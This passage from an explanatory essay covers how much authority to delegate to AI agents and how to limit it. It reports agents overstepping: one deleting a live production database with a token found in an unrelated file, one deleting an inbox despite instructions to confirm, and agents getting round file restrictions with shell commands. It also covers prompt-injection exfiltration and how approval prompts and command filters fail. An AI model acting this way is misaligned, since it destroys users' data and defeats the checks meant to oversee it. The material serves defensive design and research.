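The 50% is also an average over very different tasks. METR gives the example of GPT-5, an older model with a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A user who learns which of these groups a regular job belongs to can predict the agent's results on that job far better than they could from the horizon.

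A horizon at 99% reliability would be closer to what someone delegating a task needs, but METR doesn't publish one. Measuring it would take many more tasks, and they would have to be very short. A few broken tasks could also distort the result, because almost every failure matters at that level. METR expects high-reliability horizons to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% ones, but they would still be much shorter at any given time.

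Even the 50% figure is approximate. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The rate at which horizons double hardly changed, but a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that the time a task takes people is an uneven guide to how hard it is for AI. Across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as those that take thirty, but beyond thirty minutes the difficulty rose steadily.

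### From test tasks to real ones

METR's tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with complete instructions and success criteria that a computer can check, which most jobs lack. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer with little background could do in two hours. It has also found that agents do worse when tasks are messier or when people judge the whole result.

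METR's November tests included some work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. An agent's time horizon in programming is therefore weak evidence that it can make a good decision about which clients to drop.

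AI agents can do well at some tasks and badly at others, even within one field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how coding agents perform in the company's own research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that, without human help, these agents finished 46% of tasks lasting two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for running finished models. An engineer who gave an agent those coding tasks because it had handled the checks well would see failures rise from about one in five to three in four.

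In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the company data to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He calculates that, at 80% reliability, estimates based on METR's horizons are 33 times as long as the horizon OpenAI measured internally and 41 times as long as Google's. For the strongest models of September 2026, he reconstructs a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours and puts it at 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal horizon of about twelve minutes.

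The size of that gap is open to dispute. Naam estimated the METR horizons from another capability index instead of comparing METR's own measurements directly with the companies', and critics have questioned whether that index is the right one. He also had almost no data from Anthropic, whose models may be further ahead. But even if his ratio is ten times too large, a user who set an agent's authority by its benchmark horizon would still let it take on tasks about thirteen times too long.

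*Task-Aware Delegation Cues for LLM Agents* (Gu, 2026) proposes giving users the missing information when they delegate a task. The software would identify the type of task, show how well different models do at it, and bring in a second model as an auditor only when the risk looks high. This fits the formula, under which *C* is worth spending where *pL* is large. But Gu's signals come from people's preferences between pairs of chatbot answers, and he treats frequent ties as a sign of risk. Neither preferences nor ties measure how often an agent pays the wrong account or what that would cost.

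### Five roles for the user

So far the choice has been between delegating a job and keeping it, with or without a check. In practice there are several positions in between. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), defines five levels by what the user does. With an inbox they might look like this:

- As an *operator*, the user directs the work and the agent helps when asked, for example by suggesting a label for an open message.
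- As a *collaborator*, the user shares the planning and the sorting with the agent and can take over any part of it.
- As a *consultant*, the user answers questions about their preferences, such as which newsletters they still read, while the agent leads.
- As an *approver*, the user decides only on the actions the agent brings to them, such as deletions.
- As an *observer*, the user can watch and stop the agent, but it doesn't wait for them.

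Defining the levels this way separates autonomy from capability. An agent of any capability can work under an operator or run with only an observer, though giving a poor agent that much autonomy may be unwise. Users therefore don't have to grant more autonomy just because a new model scores better.

Mitchell and colleagues argued in 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, the far end of such a scale, because risk rises with autonomy. The formula partly supports this view. As the user becomes less involved, *d* falls, and if *L* is large enough, no realistic error rate makes up for that. But the formula doesn't support a ban on all unattended work, since an agent that can only apply labels can do very little harm.

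A user can also hold several of these roles with the same agent. They might be an observer while it labels messages, an approver before it creates a filter, and an operator for any message to the tax office.

### Raising authority in stages

A user who doesn't yet know an agent's error rate can start with close supervision and relax it as evidence comes in. Utah is doing this with medical prescriptions. In a state-approved pilot that began on October 5, 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (*Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, Becker's Hospital Review, 2026).

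For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient gets it. For patients 101 to 500, a physician reviews the decisions afterwards. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample. At every stage, the system can choose only from a short list of treatments that patients apply to the skin.

The short list keeps *L* low while *p* is unknown. The first stage is then a trial in which a physician can catch a mistake before it reaches a patient. In that trial, 100 prescriptions without an error would put the error rate below about 3%, and 500 would put it below about 0.6%. A rate of 0.6% might be acceptable for an acne cream, where the likely harm is a rash. It would be far too high for a drug that could kill one in every 200 patients who got it by mistake, unless physicians kept approving each prescription.

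Reviewing decisions afterwards shows what the system does when its choices take effect immediately, which prior approval can't show. Checking a weekly sample takes even less work and is mainly useful for spotting a change, such as a software update that makes the system worse. It could easily miss a rare error.

The same approach works at home. Someone could approve each of an agent's first twenty decisions about filing mail, then let it file alone and look through the results each evening, and later check only a few each week. They should loosen the checks only if the results were good, not merely because twenty decisions have gone by. An agent that files mail well should still need a separate trial before it can send mail, because sending has its own error rate and its mistakes do more harm.

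### How much autonomy users give

Users of Claude Code seem to follow a rough version of this path without anyone telling them to. The February 2026 study by Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of them. Among those who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

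Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving each action and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. In Feng and colleagues' terms, they move from approver to observer. The rise in interruptions suggests that they are still paying attention, but they may also have been giving the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The default setting at the time required approval for every action, so some of the change may just be people finding the setting they already wanted. Users who disliked the agent's work probably quit before reaching 750 sessions.

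On Anthropic's public interface, 87% of tool calls in the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. If complex tasks carry larger losses, they should have more human involvement than simple ones. But approving every step of a 500-step job takes a hundred times as many approvals as a five-step one, so people give up on it in the longest jobs.

The study's most ambitious claim is that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang". Part of the evidence is the length of turns. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, and only one in a thousand lasted longer than about 42 minutes, while METR had put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at nearly five hours.

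Anthropic acknowledges that these two figures aren't directly comparable. The differences in what they measure may explain the whole gap. The five hours are human working time. An agent working seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in 43 minutes, so the longest turns may already have been close to the horizon. The agent also fails half the time on tasks at the horizon, so five hours is a generous estimate of what it can handle. The median may be only 45 seconds because most people who ask for a small change to a program have no five-hour task to delegate.

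Two other findings support the claim better. The longest turns nearly doubled in length between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was steady and didn't jump when new models came out, which suggests that something other than the models had been holding autonomy back. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January, as many new users arrived. Inside Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. However, Claude judged whether each task had succeeded. Staff seem to have given the agent more autonomy, but the models and the product were improving over the same months, so staff may have intervened less only because less was going wrong.

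None of this evidence accounts for the size of the loss from a mistake. Someone who won't let an agent make $5,000 payments that it would get right 98% of the time is granting less autonomy than its skill might seem to justify, but by the formula they are correct. To establish an overhang, researchers would have to let a random selection of normally supervised jobs run unsupervised and compare the time saved with the damage. Anthropic's study made no such comparison, so it can't show that users in general are too cautious, though many people plausibly supervise harmless work too closely.

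User behaviour has also changed since February. By August 2026, Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether. Bypassing them can be reasonable on a spare machine that holds nothing valuable, but the figure doesn't separate those sessions from ones on a machine full of client files. Some users may well be giving agents too little authority and others far too much.

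### Delegation regret

Logs record what users allow, but not whether they are glad of it afterwards. For *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw. This agent runs on the user's own computer and can read files, run commands and send messages. All the students had used chatbots, but none had used an agent like this one. They worked with invented documents and a test email account.

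The agent looked up a tuition deadline, wrote and sent an email to a professor, compared three internship offers, planned a two-day schedule, and worked out which version of an assignment was ready to submit. After each task, the students rated several things from 1 to 5, including how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

On four of the tasks, students' average trust was between 3.80 and 3.95, and their wish to be asked for approval was between 2.40 and 2.85. For the email, trust was only 3.10 and the wish for approval was 4.65. All 20 students complained that the agent had sent the message without asking. Yet the submission check, which the researchers designed to have the highest stakes, got ratings much like those for finding a deadline.

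Pochampally and colleagues conclude that trust fell because the email was irreversible and another person would see it, and that high stakes alone weren't enough to lower it. They are careful about the cause because the two tasks differed in several ways at once. It seems especially important that in the submission check the agent only recommended a file and never submitted the assignment, so the student could look at the file first and still prevent the loss. Students also thought the agent had done the email task least well, giving it an average success rating of 3.70 when every other task got at least 4.30, so some of the drop in trust may simply reflect a weaker email.

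The study describes students as having "calibrated" their trust to each task. Their trust did vary between tasks, but the study didn't compare their ratings with how often the agent failed, so it can't show that their trust matched the agent's reliability.

Its most useful idea is *delegation regret*, in which a user accepts that the agent did the job competently but regrets that it acted without further permission. Most students thought the email's content was adequate or good. In the schedule task, eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file to their folder, although the schedule was useful. The formula treats an adequate email as a success worth *B* and leaves out any unease the user feels about it, although that unease may make them slower to delegate next time.

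Users can regret an agent's action even when they authorized it. One student admitted telling the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought "there should exist a guardrail to prevent it from taking final actions". The student had given permission before seeing the text, and after seeing it wanted the chance to add or remove something. Users can't assess an email that hasn't been written yet, so they may be unhappy with the result even if the agent follows their instructions exactly.

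The experiment by Dizon and colleagues found no significant link between risk and use of an assistant. Despite the apparent conflict, this is compatible with the other result, because the experiment counted how often people used the assistant, while the other study asked them what they wanted. Someone can badly want a confirmation step before a deletion and still let the assistant delete without one. Dizon and colleagues therefore recommend building confirmations, previews and undo into the agent's workflow rather than relying on users to withhold risky tasks.

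Pochampally and colleagues suggest setting authority by type of action. An agent might never ask before searching files, ask once before writing them and remember the answer, and always ask before sending an email. They warn that users who find a long menu of such settings too complicated may allow everything or forbid everything. The email task needed only one setting, which would require the agent to show the student the message before sending it. The agent could have read the notes and written the message without interruption.

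## Limits enforced outside the agent

In early 2026, a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting, but it deleted messages from a real inbox anyway. The instruction was clear, but it was only text in the model's input. For it to work, the model had to retain it, apply it to deletions, and stop before deleting anything.

An agent may not follow an instruction, but an enforced limit doesn't depend on the model's cooperation because ordinary software applies it. If an agent's credentials don't allow deletion, the mail service will reject its requests to delete messages, whether the agent is mistaken, overeager, misaligned or following instructions a stranger planted.

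Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 56 of them, the agent failed to follow an instruction from the user. The agent ignored the instruction in 38 cases, and in 28 the harness dropped it while shortening a long conversation (some reports involved both). A better model might ignore fewer instructions, but it still couldn't follow those the harness had dropped.

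Many users put lasting instructions in a rules file, which the harness gives the model in every session, so the instructions are harder to lose. But as Wang and colleagues point out, the model still has to interpret and follow the rules, using the same abilities that a prompt injection may have compromised.

### A rules file and a gate

Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, set out to compare a rules file with an enforced limit. (Markdown is the plain-text format people usually use for these files.) Four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model) worked on small programs with a 278-word rules file, a neutral file of about the same length, or no file. Dhuri turned off the prompts that normally ask a user for permission.

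All the agents except Gemini CLI also faced four temptations to overstep, and for these the rules file included an extra rule against the action in question:

- The service they needed refused their request, while a forbidden older route would have worked.
- Their access token had expired or was for the wrong system, and a more powerful one lay in a nearby file, next to instructions for a destructive command.
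- A planted note told them to send their token to another address.
- A project file recommended an invented software package.

In some runs of the first three tests, Dhuri put a gate between the agents and an imitation online service. The gate was a simple filter with a list of forbidden requests and no model. Agents attempted a forbidden request in 5 of the 90 runs with the gate, and it blocked every one. All five runs used OpenCode; three were among the 45 without a rules file and two among the 45 with one. The 45 runs with the neutral file had no gate, and the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of them.

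Dhuri declined to conclude whether the file changes what agents do at a boundary. The no-file and rules-file conditions were meant to run both with and without the gate, but a script error put the gate in front of all of them. As a result, nobody knows how often those agents would have crossed the boundary without it. Each condition also had only 15 runs per temptation, below the minimum of 20 that Dhuri had set in advance. The gate's perfect record is less impressive than it looks, because Dhuri built the traps and so knew exactly which requests to put on the list.

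The file may still have had some effect. In one test without it, OpenCode used a powerful token it had found in all five runs. With the file present, no such token reached the service in five runs, though the gate blocked one attempt. Dhuri also cites ContextCov, a system that turns the rules in such files into checks outside the model. Agents complied 88.3% of the time with those checks and 67.0% when the same rules were only in the prompt. Written rules are worth having because they can reduce how often an agent tries something forbidden, but they can't guarantee that an attempt will fail.

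They can also make an agent's work worse. Codex CLI's average score on hidden tests of its work fell from 99.0% to 67.7% under the rules file, mainly because it applied one rule more strictly than the other agents did.

### Limits a user can set

*Least privilege* means giving an agent only the access its task needs, for only as long as it needs it. The simplest way to apply it is to separate read access from write access. An agent that summarizes a mailbox doesn't need to delete anything. Among the reports of real or demonstrated harm that Zhong and colleagues studied, 44% involved overwriting or corrupting files and 39% involved deleting them. Read-only access would have prevented both, although many of those jobs required the agent to write something. The other 17% were leaks, which require only read access and some way to send data out. An agent that reads private files should therefore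 have as few ways as possible to send data out.

Credentials should expire soon after the job ends. Many are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them, so a thief can use a copy until it expires or someone cancels it. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) recommends short-lived tokens that work only for the program that received them. A short lifetime does little to restrain the agent itself, which may do damage within seconds.

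A sandbox confines an agent's commands to certain files and network addresses. Zhong and colleagues found 41 reports in which the sandbox didn't suit the job. Some sandboxes blocked legitimate work, such as running a program's tests. Others held files the agent could delete or passwords it could leak. Dhuri ran agents in a container with almost no network access but accidentally left access keys for four AI companies inside it. One agent listed its settings and printed all the keys. Users should check what a sandbox contains before starting an agent in it.

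Caps limit how much an agent can spend or how fast it can act. The payments agent with a 2% error rate loses the user $90.20 per payment on average because a mistake costs $5,000. If it pays from a prepaid card that holds $200, a mistake costs at most $200 and the average value rises to at least $5.80. This cap suits only small bills, and it doesn't stop a wrong payment of $150. Dhuri's experiment had a cap on the credit that paid for Gemini CLI. When the credit ran out at about two in the morning, the provider refused further requests and 83 planned series of tasks stopped. The cap worked with nobody watching, but it also stopped work that Dhuri wanted done.

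A limit on how fast an agent can act gives the user time to notice a problem. Limited to twenty deletions an hour, an agent would need twenty hours to delete four hundred messages. The limit doesn't help when a single action can delete everything.

Snapshots are saved copies of an earlier state. They let the user undo changes an agent has made, but they can't take back a leaked password or a sent email. In the reports where Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered from the damage, 40% involved some permanent loss. A snapshot helps only if the agent can't delete it. Programmers often rely on Git, which records earlier versions of their code, but it keeps that history in an ordinary folder that an agent can overwrite.

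### The PocketOS deletion

On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental businesses. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. The agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a staging environment, a test version of the service. When it hit a credential problem, it decided to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file.

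PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to the company's whole account with Railway, its hosting provider. The volume held live data, and deleting it took one request and nine seconds.

The agent was assigned to work only on the test version, and Crane says it broke written rules against guessing and against running destructive commands unasked. These limits did not restrict what it could access, because an agent can open anything that a credential it finds will unlock. A user who wants to know how much access an agent has should search for old passwords and tokens on the machine where it will run.

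In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Mahmoud Abdelwahab gives Railway's side and confirms that the agent used an account-wide token it had found on disk. Crane wrote that Railway had no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab says that it did, but that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. Apart from a system for third-party apps, the token types he lists limit access by workspace, project or environment, not by action. A token for changing domains in the live project could therefore presumably still have deleted that project's data.

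Railway's dashboard gave users 48 hours to undo a deletion, but this request went directly to Railway's systems, where deletions took effect at once. Railway also stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so Crane at first had to restore a three-month-old copy. Car rental businesses spent that Saturday serving customers whose bookings had vanished. According to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026), Railway recovered the data two days after the deletion. It later extended the 48-hour delay to direct requests.

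The delay is a better safeguard than another written rule because it works no matter which token the agent finds. Keeping the token out of the agent's reach would also have prevented the deletion.

### Why file protections fail

Weak protections in the harness contributed to 218 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied. In 77 cases, the harness restricted its own tools for reading and changing files, but the agent could get around the restrictions by running operating system commands. If the harness blocked its tool from opening a file, for example, the agent could display the file with a standard command.

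Some harnesses try to close this gap by filtering commands by their wording, and such filters were involved in 52 reports. Blocking "rm", the usual command for deleting a file, doesn't stop an agent from deleting the file with a line of Python. A seemingly harmless command can also run a script that does almost anything. These filters are outside the model, but they don't reliably limit what the agent can do, because they check a command's wording instead of its effect.

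The reports can't show how often agents damage files, because people rarely post when nothing goes wrong. They are better evidence of how protections fail.

Zhong and colleagues propose putting the limits in the filesystem, the part of the operating system that stores and retrieves files, because every command that touches a file must go through it, however the agent words the command. Their filesystem, YoloFS, keeps the agent's changes separate from the originals until the user accepts them. It also takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed, so the agent can go back if something looks wrong. If a command tries to open a file that the user hasn't yet allowed or forbidden, YoloFS pauses the command and asks the user, who can save the answer as a rule. The agent can't accept its own changes or answer these questions itself.

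YoloFS was tested on 11 jobs in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect. For example, a tool for tidying code also deleted documentation. Without YoloFS, Claude Code failed to prevent the damage in ten of the jobs. With YoloFS, it detected and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, it treated the changes as normal, but the original files were still safe because the user hadn't accepted the changes. The projects had at most 41 lines of code, so a missing file was easy to spot. An agent would probably notice fewer problems in a folder of ten thousand files, though the originals would be just as safe.

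### Passing authority to another agent

Agents can also hand parts of a job to other agents, along with the access needed to do them. This raises the *confused deputy* problem, which Norm Hardy named in 1988. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its legitimate authority for them.

*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a confidential contract. The agent passes the formatting to a second agent. The contract contains a planted instruction to send the confidential terms to an outside address. If the second agent has inherited access to the wider internet, which it doesn't need for formatting, it may follow that instruction.

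The remedy is *attenuation*, the rule that authority passed to a sub-agent may only shrink. In DelegateGuard, each permission specifies a purpose, the kinds of data it covers, the allowed operations and destinations, and how many more times the holder may pass authority on. A new permission is valid only if every part of it fits within the permission it came from. Here is the paper's example with a third agent that only delivers the finished summary. All three permissions cover the same confidential text.

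| Agent | Purpose | Allowed operations | Allowed destinations | Further handovers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Summarize the contract | Read, edit, send, delegate | The user, internal systems | 2 |
| Formatter | Format the summary | Edit, send, delegate | The user | 1 |
| Messenger | Deliver the formatted summary | Send | The user | 0 |

Suppose the formatter obeys the planted clause and tries to send the terms to the outside address. The request fails because that address isn't among its permitted destinations. It then tries to create a helper that can send them there, but this also fails because it can't pass on access it doesn't have. Asking the orchestrator wouldn't work either. If *A*₁, *A*₂ and *A*₃ are the sets of actions open to the three agents in order, the rule guarantees *A*₃ ⊆ *A*₂ ⊆ *A*₁. However long the chain gets, no agent in it can do anything the user's original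 grant didn't allow.

Cancelling, or *revoking*, a permission also has to cancel any permissions passed down from it. If the user cancels the job, the orchestrator's permission ends, and so do the formatter's and the messenger's. Otherwise a messenger that was waiting to run could send an unwanted summary an hour later.

### Testing the rule

DelegateGuard enforces attenuation with a monitor outside the models. For each proposed action, the monitor checks that the right agent is acting, that the action fits every part of the permission, and that no permission further up the chain has been revoked. In one test, two small open models read planted instructions in 45 scenarios. One model proposed what the attacker wanted in 42 scenarios and the other in 44. The monitor blocked all of these proposals. Its decisions don't depend on which model proposes the action.

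Tran-Truong and colleagues also compared DelegateGuard with a plain list of allowed destinations. Each let three leaks through in 26 attacks designed to stay mostly within the agent's authority. In ten other cases, an agent either acted after the user had cancelled the job or sent the wrong data to an allowed destination. DelegateGuard blocked all ten, while the list permitted them. For one agent doing one short job, a simple list may be nearly as good.

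Dantuluri and Sundi take a similar approach with a *broker*, a program that issues a narrower, short-lived token at each handover and checks every tool call. They simulated 2,000 handovers in an invented organization with 8,100 possible actions. A hijacked sub-agent with an unrestricted token could take all 8,100, while one with a token from the broker could take an average of 1.5. The second number is the size of the sub-agent's task, so the result confirms that the broker works as designed but doesn't show how well anyone could divide real work into such small permissions. The test didn't use a live model, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a related product.

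They surveyed existing software and found that LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, three popular toolkits for building agents, had no built-in limits of this kind. A company that uses one of them has to add its own limits or buy a product that provides them.

### Do limits make agents useless?

An agent is useful partly because nobody has to plan its work in advance, and a tight limit can block a step that nobody foresaw. When Tran-Truong and colleagues tested DelegateGuard with a user's grant that didn't include permission to send, it blocked all 45 legitimate jobs. Limits that are too tight may also protect nothing, because users may turn them off. One Cursor user in the reports turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

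The objection is strongest against fixed limits. On 112 routine file tasks, Gemini CLI succeeded only 75% of the time, mostly because its built-in rules blocked files outside the project folder. Claude Code completed 98% of the tasks and needed the user 0.9 times per task on average. With YoloFS, it completed 99% and needed the user 0.4 times. Codex, using its own sandbox, completed 100% and also needed the user 0.4 times. These results show that an agent can have real limits and still do ordinary work with few interruptions. However, each task was a single operation, such as copying a file, so the results don't show how limits affect a long project.

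Users can keep more of an agent's usefulness by making its actions reversible instead of forbidding them. An agent that can edit any file in a staged copy is hardly restricted. Some loss of usefulness is unavoidable. For example, an agent that can pay only approved suppliers has to stop when a new one sends a bill, but that delay is worth accepting if a mistake could cost $5,000.

### Harm within the limits

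No limit on access can stop a harmful action that the user's own permissions allow. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added a single outside address to the permitted destinations for convenience, 30 of their 45 attacks succeeded even though the monitor worked perfectly, because the address should not have been permitted.

The DelegateGuard paper proves that even a sensible grant of authority must leave a gap. Suppose an agent may post comments on a public code review site. The monitor checks who is posting, why, what kind of data is involved and where it is going, but it doesn't read the comment. A comment that contains a secret can match a harmless one on all of these points, so if the monitor allows one, it must allow the other. In the paper's test with longer conversations, DelegateGuard cut the number of attacks that leaked data from 38 in 45 to 9, all of them through public review comments.

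A filter that reads the content can close this gap, but it has to distinguish legitimate disclosures from leaks. The researchers tried one that blocked any message containing the secret. It stopped every leak but also blocked four of the five legitimate jobs, because the user had asked the agent to send confidential text to the right person. Similarly, an agent's credentials can restrict it to emailing a particular client's address, but somebody still has to judge whether the message should go.

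## Asking the user before the agent acts

The user is the obvious person to judge whether a message should be sent, so many agents pause before certain actions and show an approval prompt, which asks the user to allow or refuse the action. This gives a person the final decision, but how much it protects them depends on what information the prompt includes and how many other prompts they have already answered that day.

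Current products don't ask users for permission especially well. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found large gaps in usability, transparency and user control, particularly between the academic designs and the commercial products.

### From tool call to click

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to check the invoices from suppliers against the accounts and then email the outside auditor, with the restriction "summary totals only". The agent later requests a tool call that would email a file named report.csv to the auditor.

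The harness holds the call and checks it against any saved rules. It runs the call immediately if a rule allows it and rejects the call if a rule forbids it. Otherwise, the harness pauses the agent and shows the user a short description of the action, with buttons to allow or refuse it. The user sees a permitted tool, an approved recipient and an ordinary file name, and clicks "allow", so the harness sends the file.

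But report.csv contains the raw invoice rows. Several steps earlier, the agent had read a supplier's note with planted instructions and copied the rows into the file. The user has approved the one thing they had ruled out, and reading the approval prompt more carefully would not have helped.

An approval protects the user only if three conditions hold, any of which can fail: the user reads the prompt, the prompt accurately describes what the action will do, and the harness then runs that same action.

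### Too many prompts

Users approve 97% of the permission prompts in Claude Code, according to Anthropic. Anthropic suspects that many users click by reflex, but the approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because most of the commands are probably harmless and a careful user would approve them too. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they are still willing to say no. But they may reject a plan because they wanted the work done another way, so the 39% doesn't show that they examine plans for danger.

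Many users also set up their tools to show fewer prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run some commands without asking. Many of these rules allow any Python or JavaScript program, which in practice lets the agent do almost anything. At some point, 62% of users had turned the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for a command. A design that asks constantly can therefore leave users less protected than one that asks rarely.

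To find out whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester allowed it. Only the displayed text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

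The testers refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer, a second model that allows or blocks actions in the user's place, blocked 937, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed the same.

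Anthropic sells Claude Code, and it published these results to explain why it was making the automated reviewer the default. That is a good reason for someone else to repeat the experiment, especially with a different set of dangerous commands, but not to dismiss a gap of 75 percentage points. Willison, who had predicted a security disaster for coding agents in 2026, accepted that people who must click "OK" every few steps won't stay safe. He also noted that the reviewer had missed 11% of the commands, and asked for independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about prompt injection.

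The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a wrong click couldn't harm their work. People would probably look harder at a command that threatened their own files, so 13.6% may be too low for ordinary users. It could also be too high, because the testers knew they were being evaluated and the planted commands were clearly dangerous, while a real one might look routine. The experiment is better evidence that the reviewer beat inattentive people than that it would beat an engineer checking a change to their own live database.

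The drop from 17% to 5% fits approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. But fatigue can't be the main explanation for the poor results, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands early in a session, before they had much chance to get tired. They may not have understood the commands, or may not have expected to find anything wrong.

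Anthropic's data from real use supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. The company had a model review sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model looked for actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that did harm as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Such harm appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. Nobody assigned users to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

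### A simulation of a tired reviewer

If every prompt makes people a little less attentive, there may be a point at which asking more often makes an agent less safe. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, built a simulation to explore this. A guard scores each action for risk and sends those above a threshold to a human reviewer, while the rest run automatically. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action depends on *n*, the number of prompts they have handled so far, and *K*, the number they can handle before they start to tire:

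*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *K*))

If *K* is 25, the reviewer catches everything for the first 25 prompts. Their reliability then falls by two percentage points with each further prompt, to 60% after 45 prompts and a minimum of 20% after 65.

Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions, weighted towards cases that are hard to classify:

| Prompts before tiring (*K*) | Safest share of actions to send to the reviewer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
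|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, safety is highest when the guard asks the reviewer about only some actions, because prompts about harmless actions use up attention the reviewer needs for dangerous ones. An attacker could exploit this by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. If *K* is 25 and the guard asks about 88% of routine actions, a malicious action that follows 50 harmless ones gets past the reviewer 40% of the time. If the guard asks about only 26% of routine actions, the attacker needs about 100 harmless ones before the attack has any chance of succeeding.

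This is a simulation, not a study of people. Turan assumed the shape of the curve, and the peak follows from that assumption. If people tired slowly enough, showing them everything would still be safest. Turan also assumed that a fresh reviewer never misses anything, which is very generous given that Anthropic's testers caught only 17% early on. The model gives a plausible reason to ask less often, but we can't use it to work out how many prompts a day are too many. That would require measurements of real reviewers, which Turan proposes as the next step.

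### Prompts that show a command and not its effect

Fewer prompts wouldn't have helped the user with the invoices, who needed to know what was in the file. Hossain and colleagues tested how much such information helps. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers, each of whom approved or refused 12 actions proposed by an agent. Half of the actions broke a limit the user had set. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

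| What the prompt showed | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the tool call | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instruction and a full log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, with a statement of their combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

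For the invoices, the statement of combined effect would be that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. The statement wouldn't label this a violation. The user's own instruction would appear above it, and the user would compare the two.

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. The benefit of the final step, which only organized the same facts better, is less certain. After adjustment, it lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the plausible range runs from a drop of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. It also didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of earlier steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 unsafe actions with either design.

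Real users would probably do worse than these volunteers, who had nothing else to do and for whom, on average, half the requests were bad. In daily use, dangerous requests are rare, and people don't look hard for something they almost never see. Better prompts also take longer to read. A hundred of the most informative ones would take about 55 minutes, so they are practical only if the agent rarely asks.

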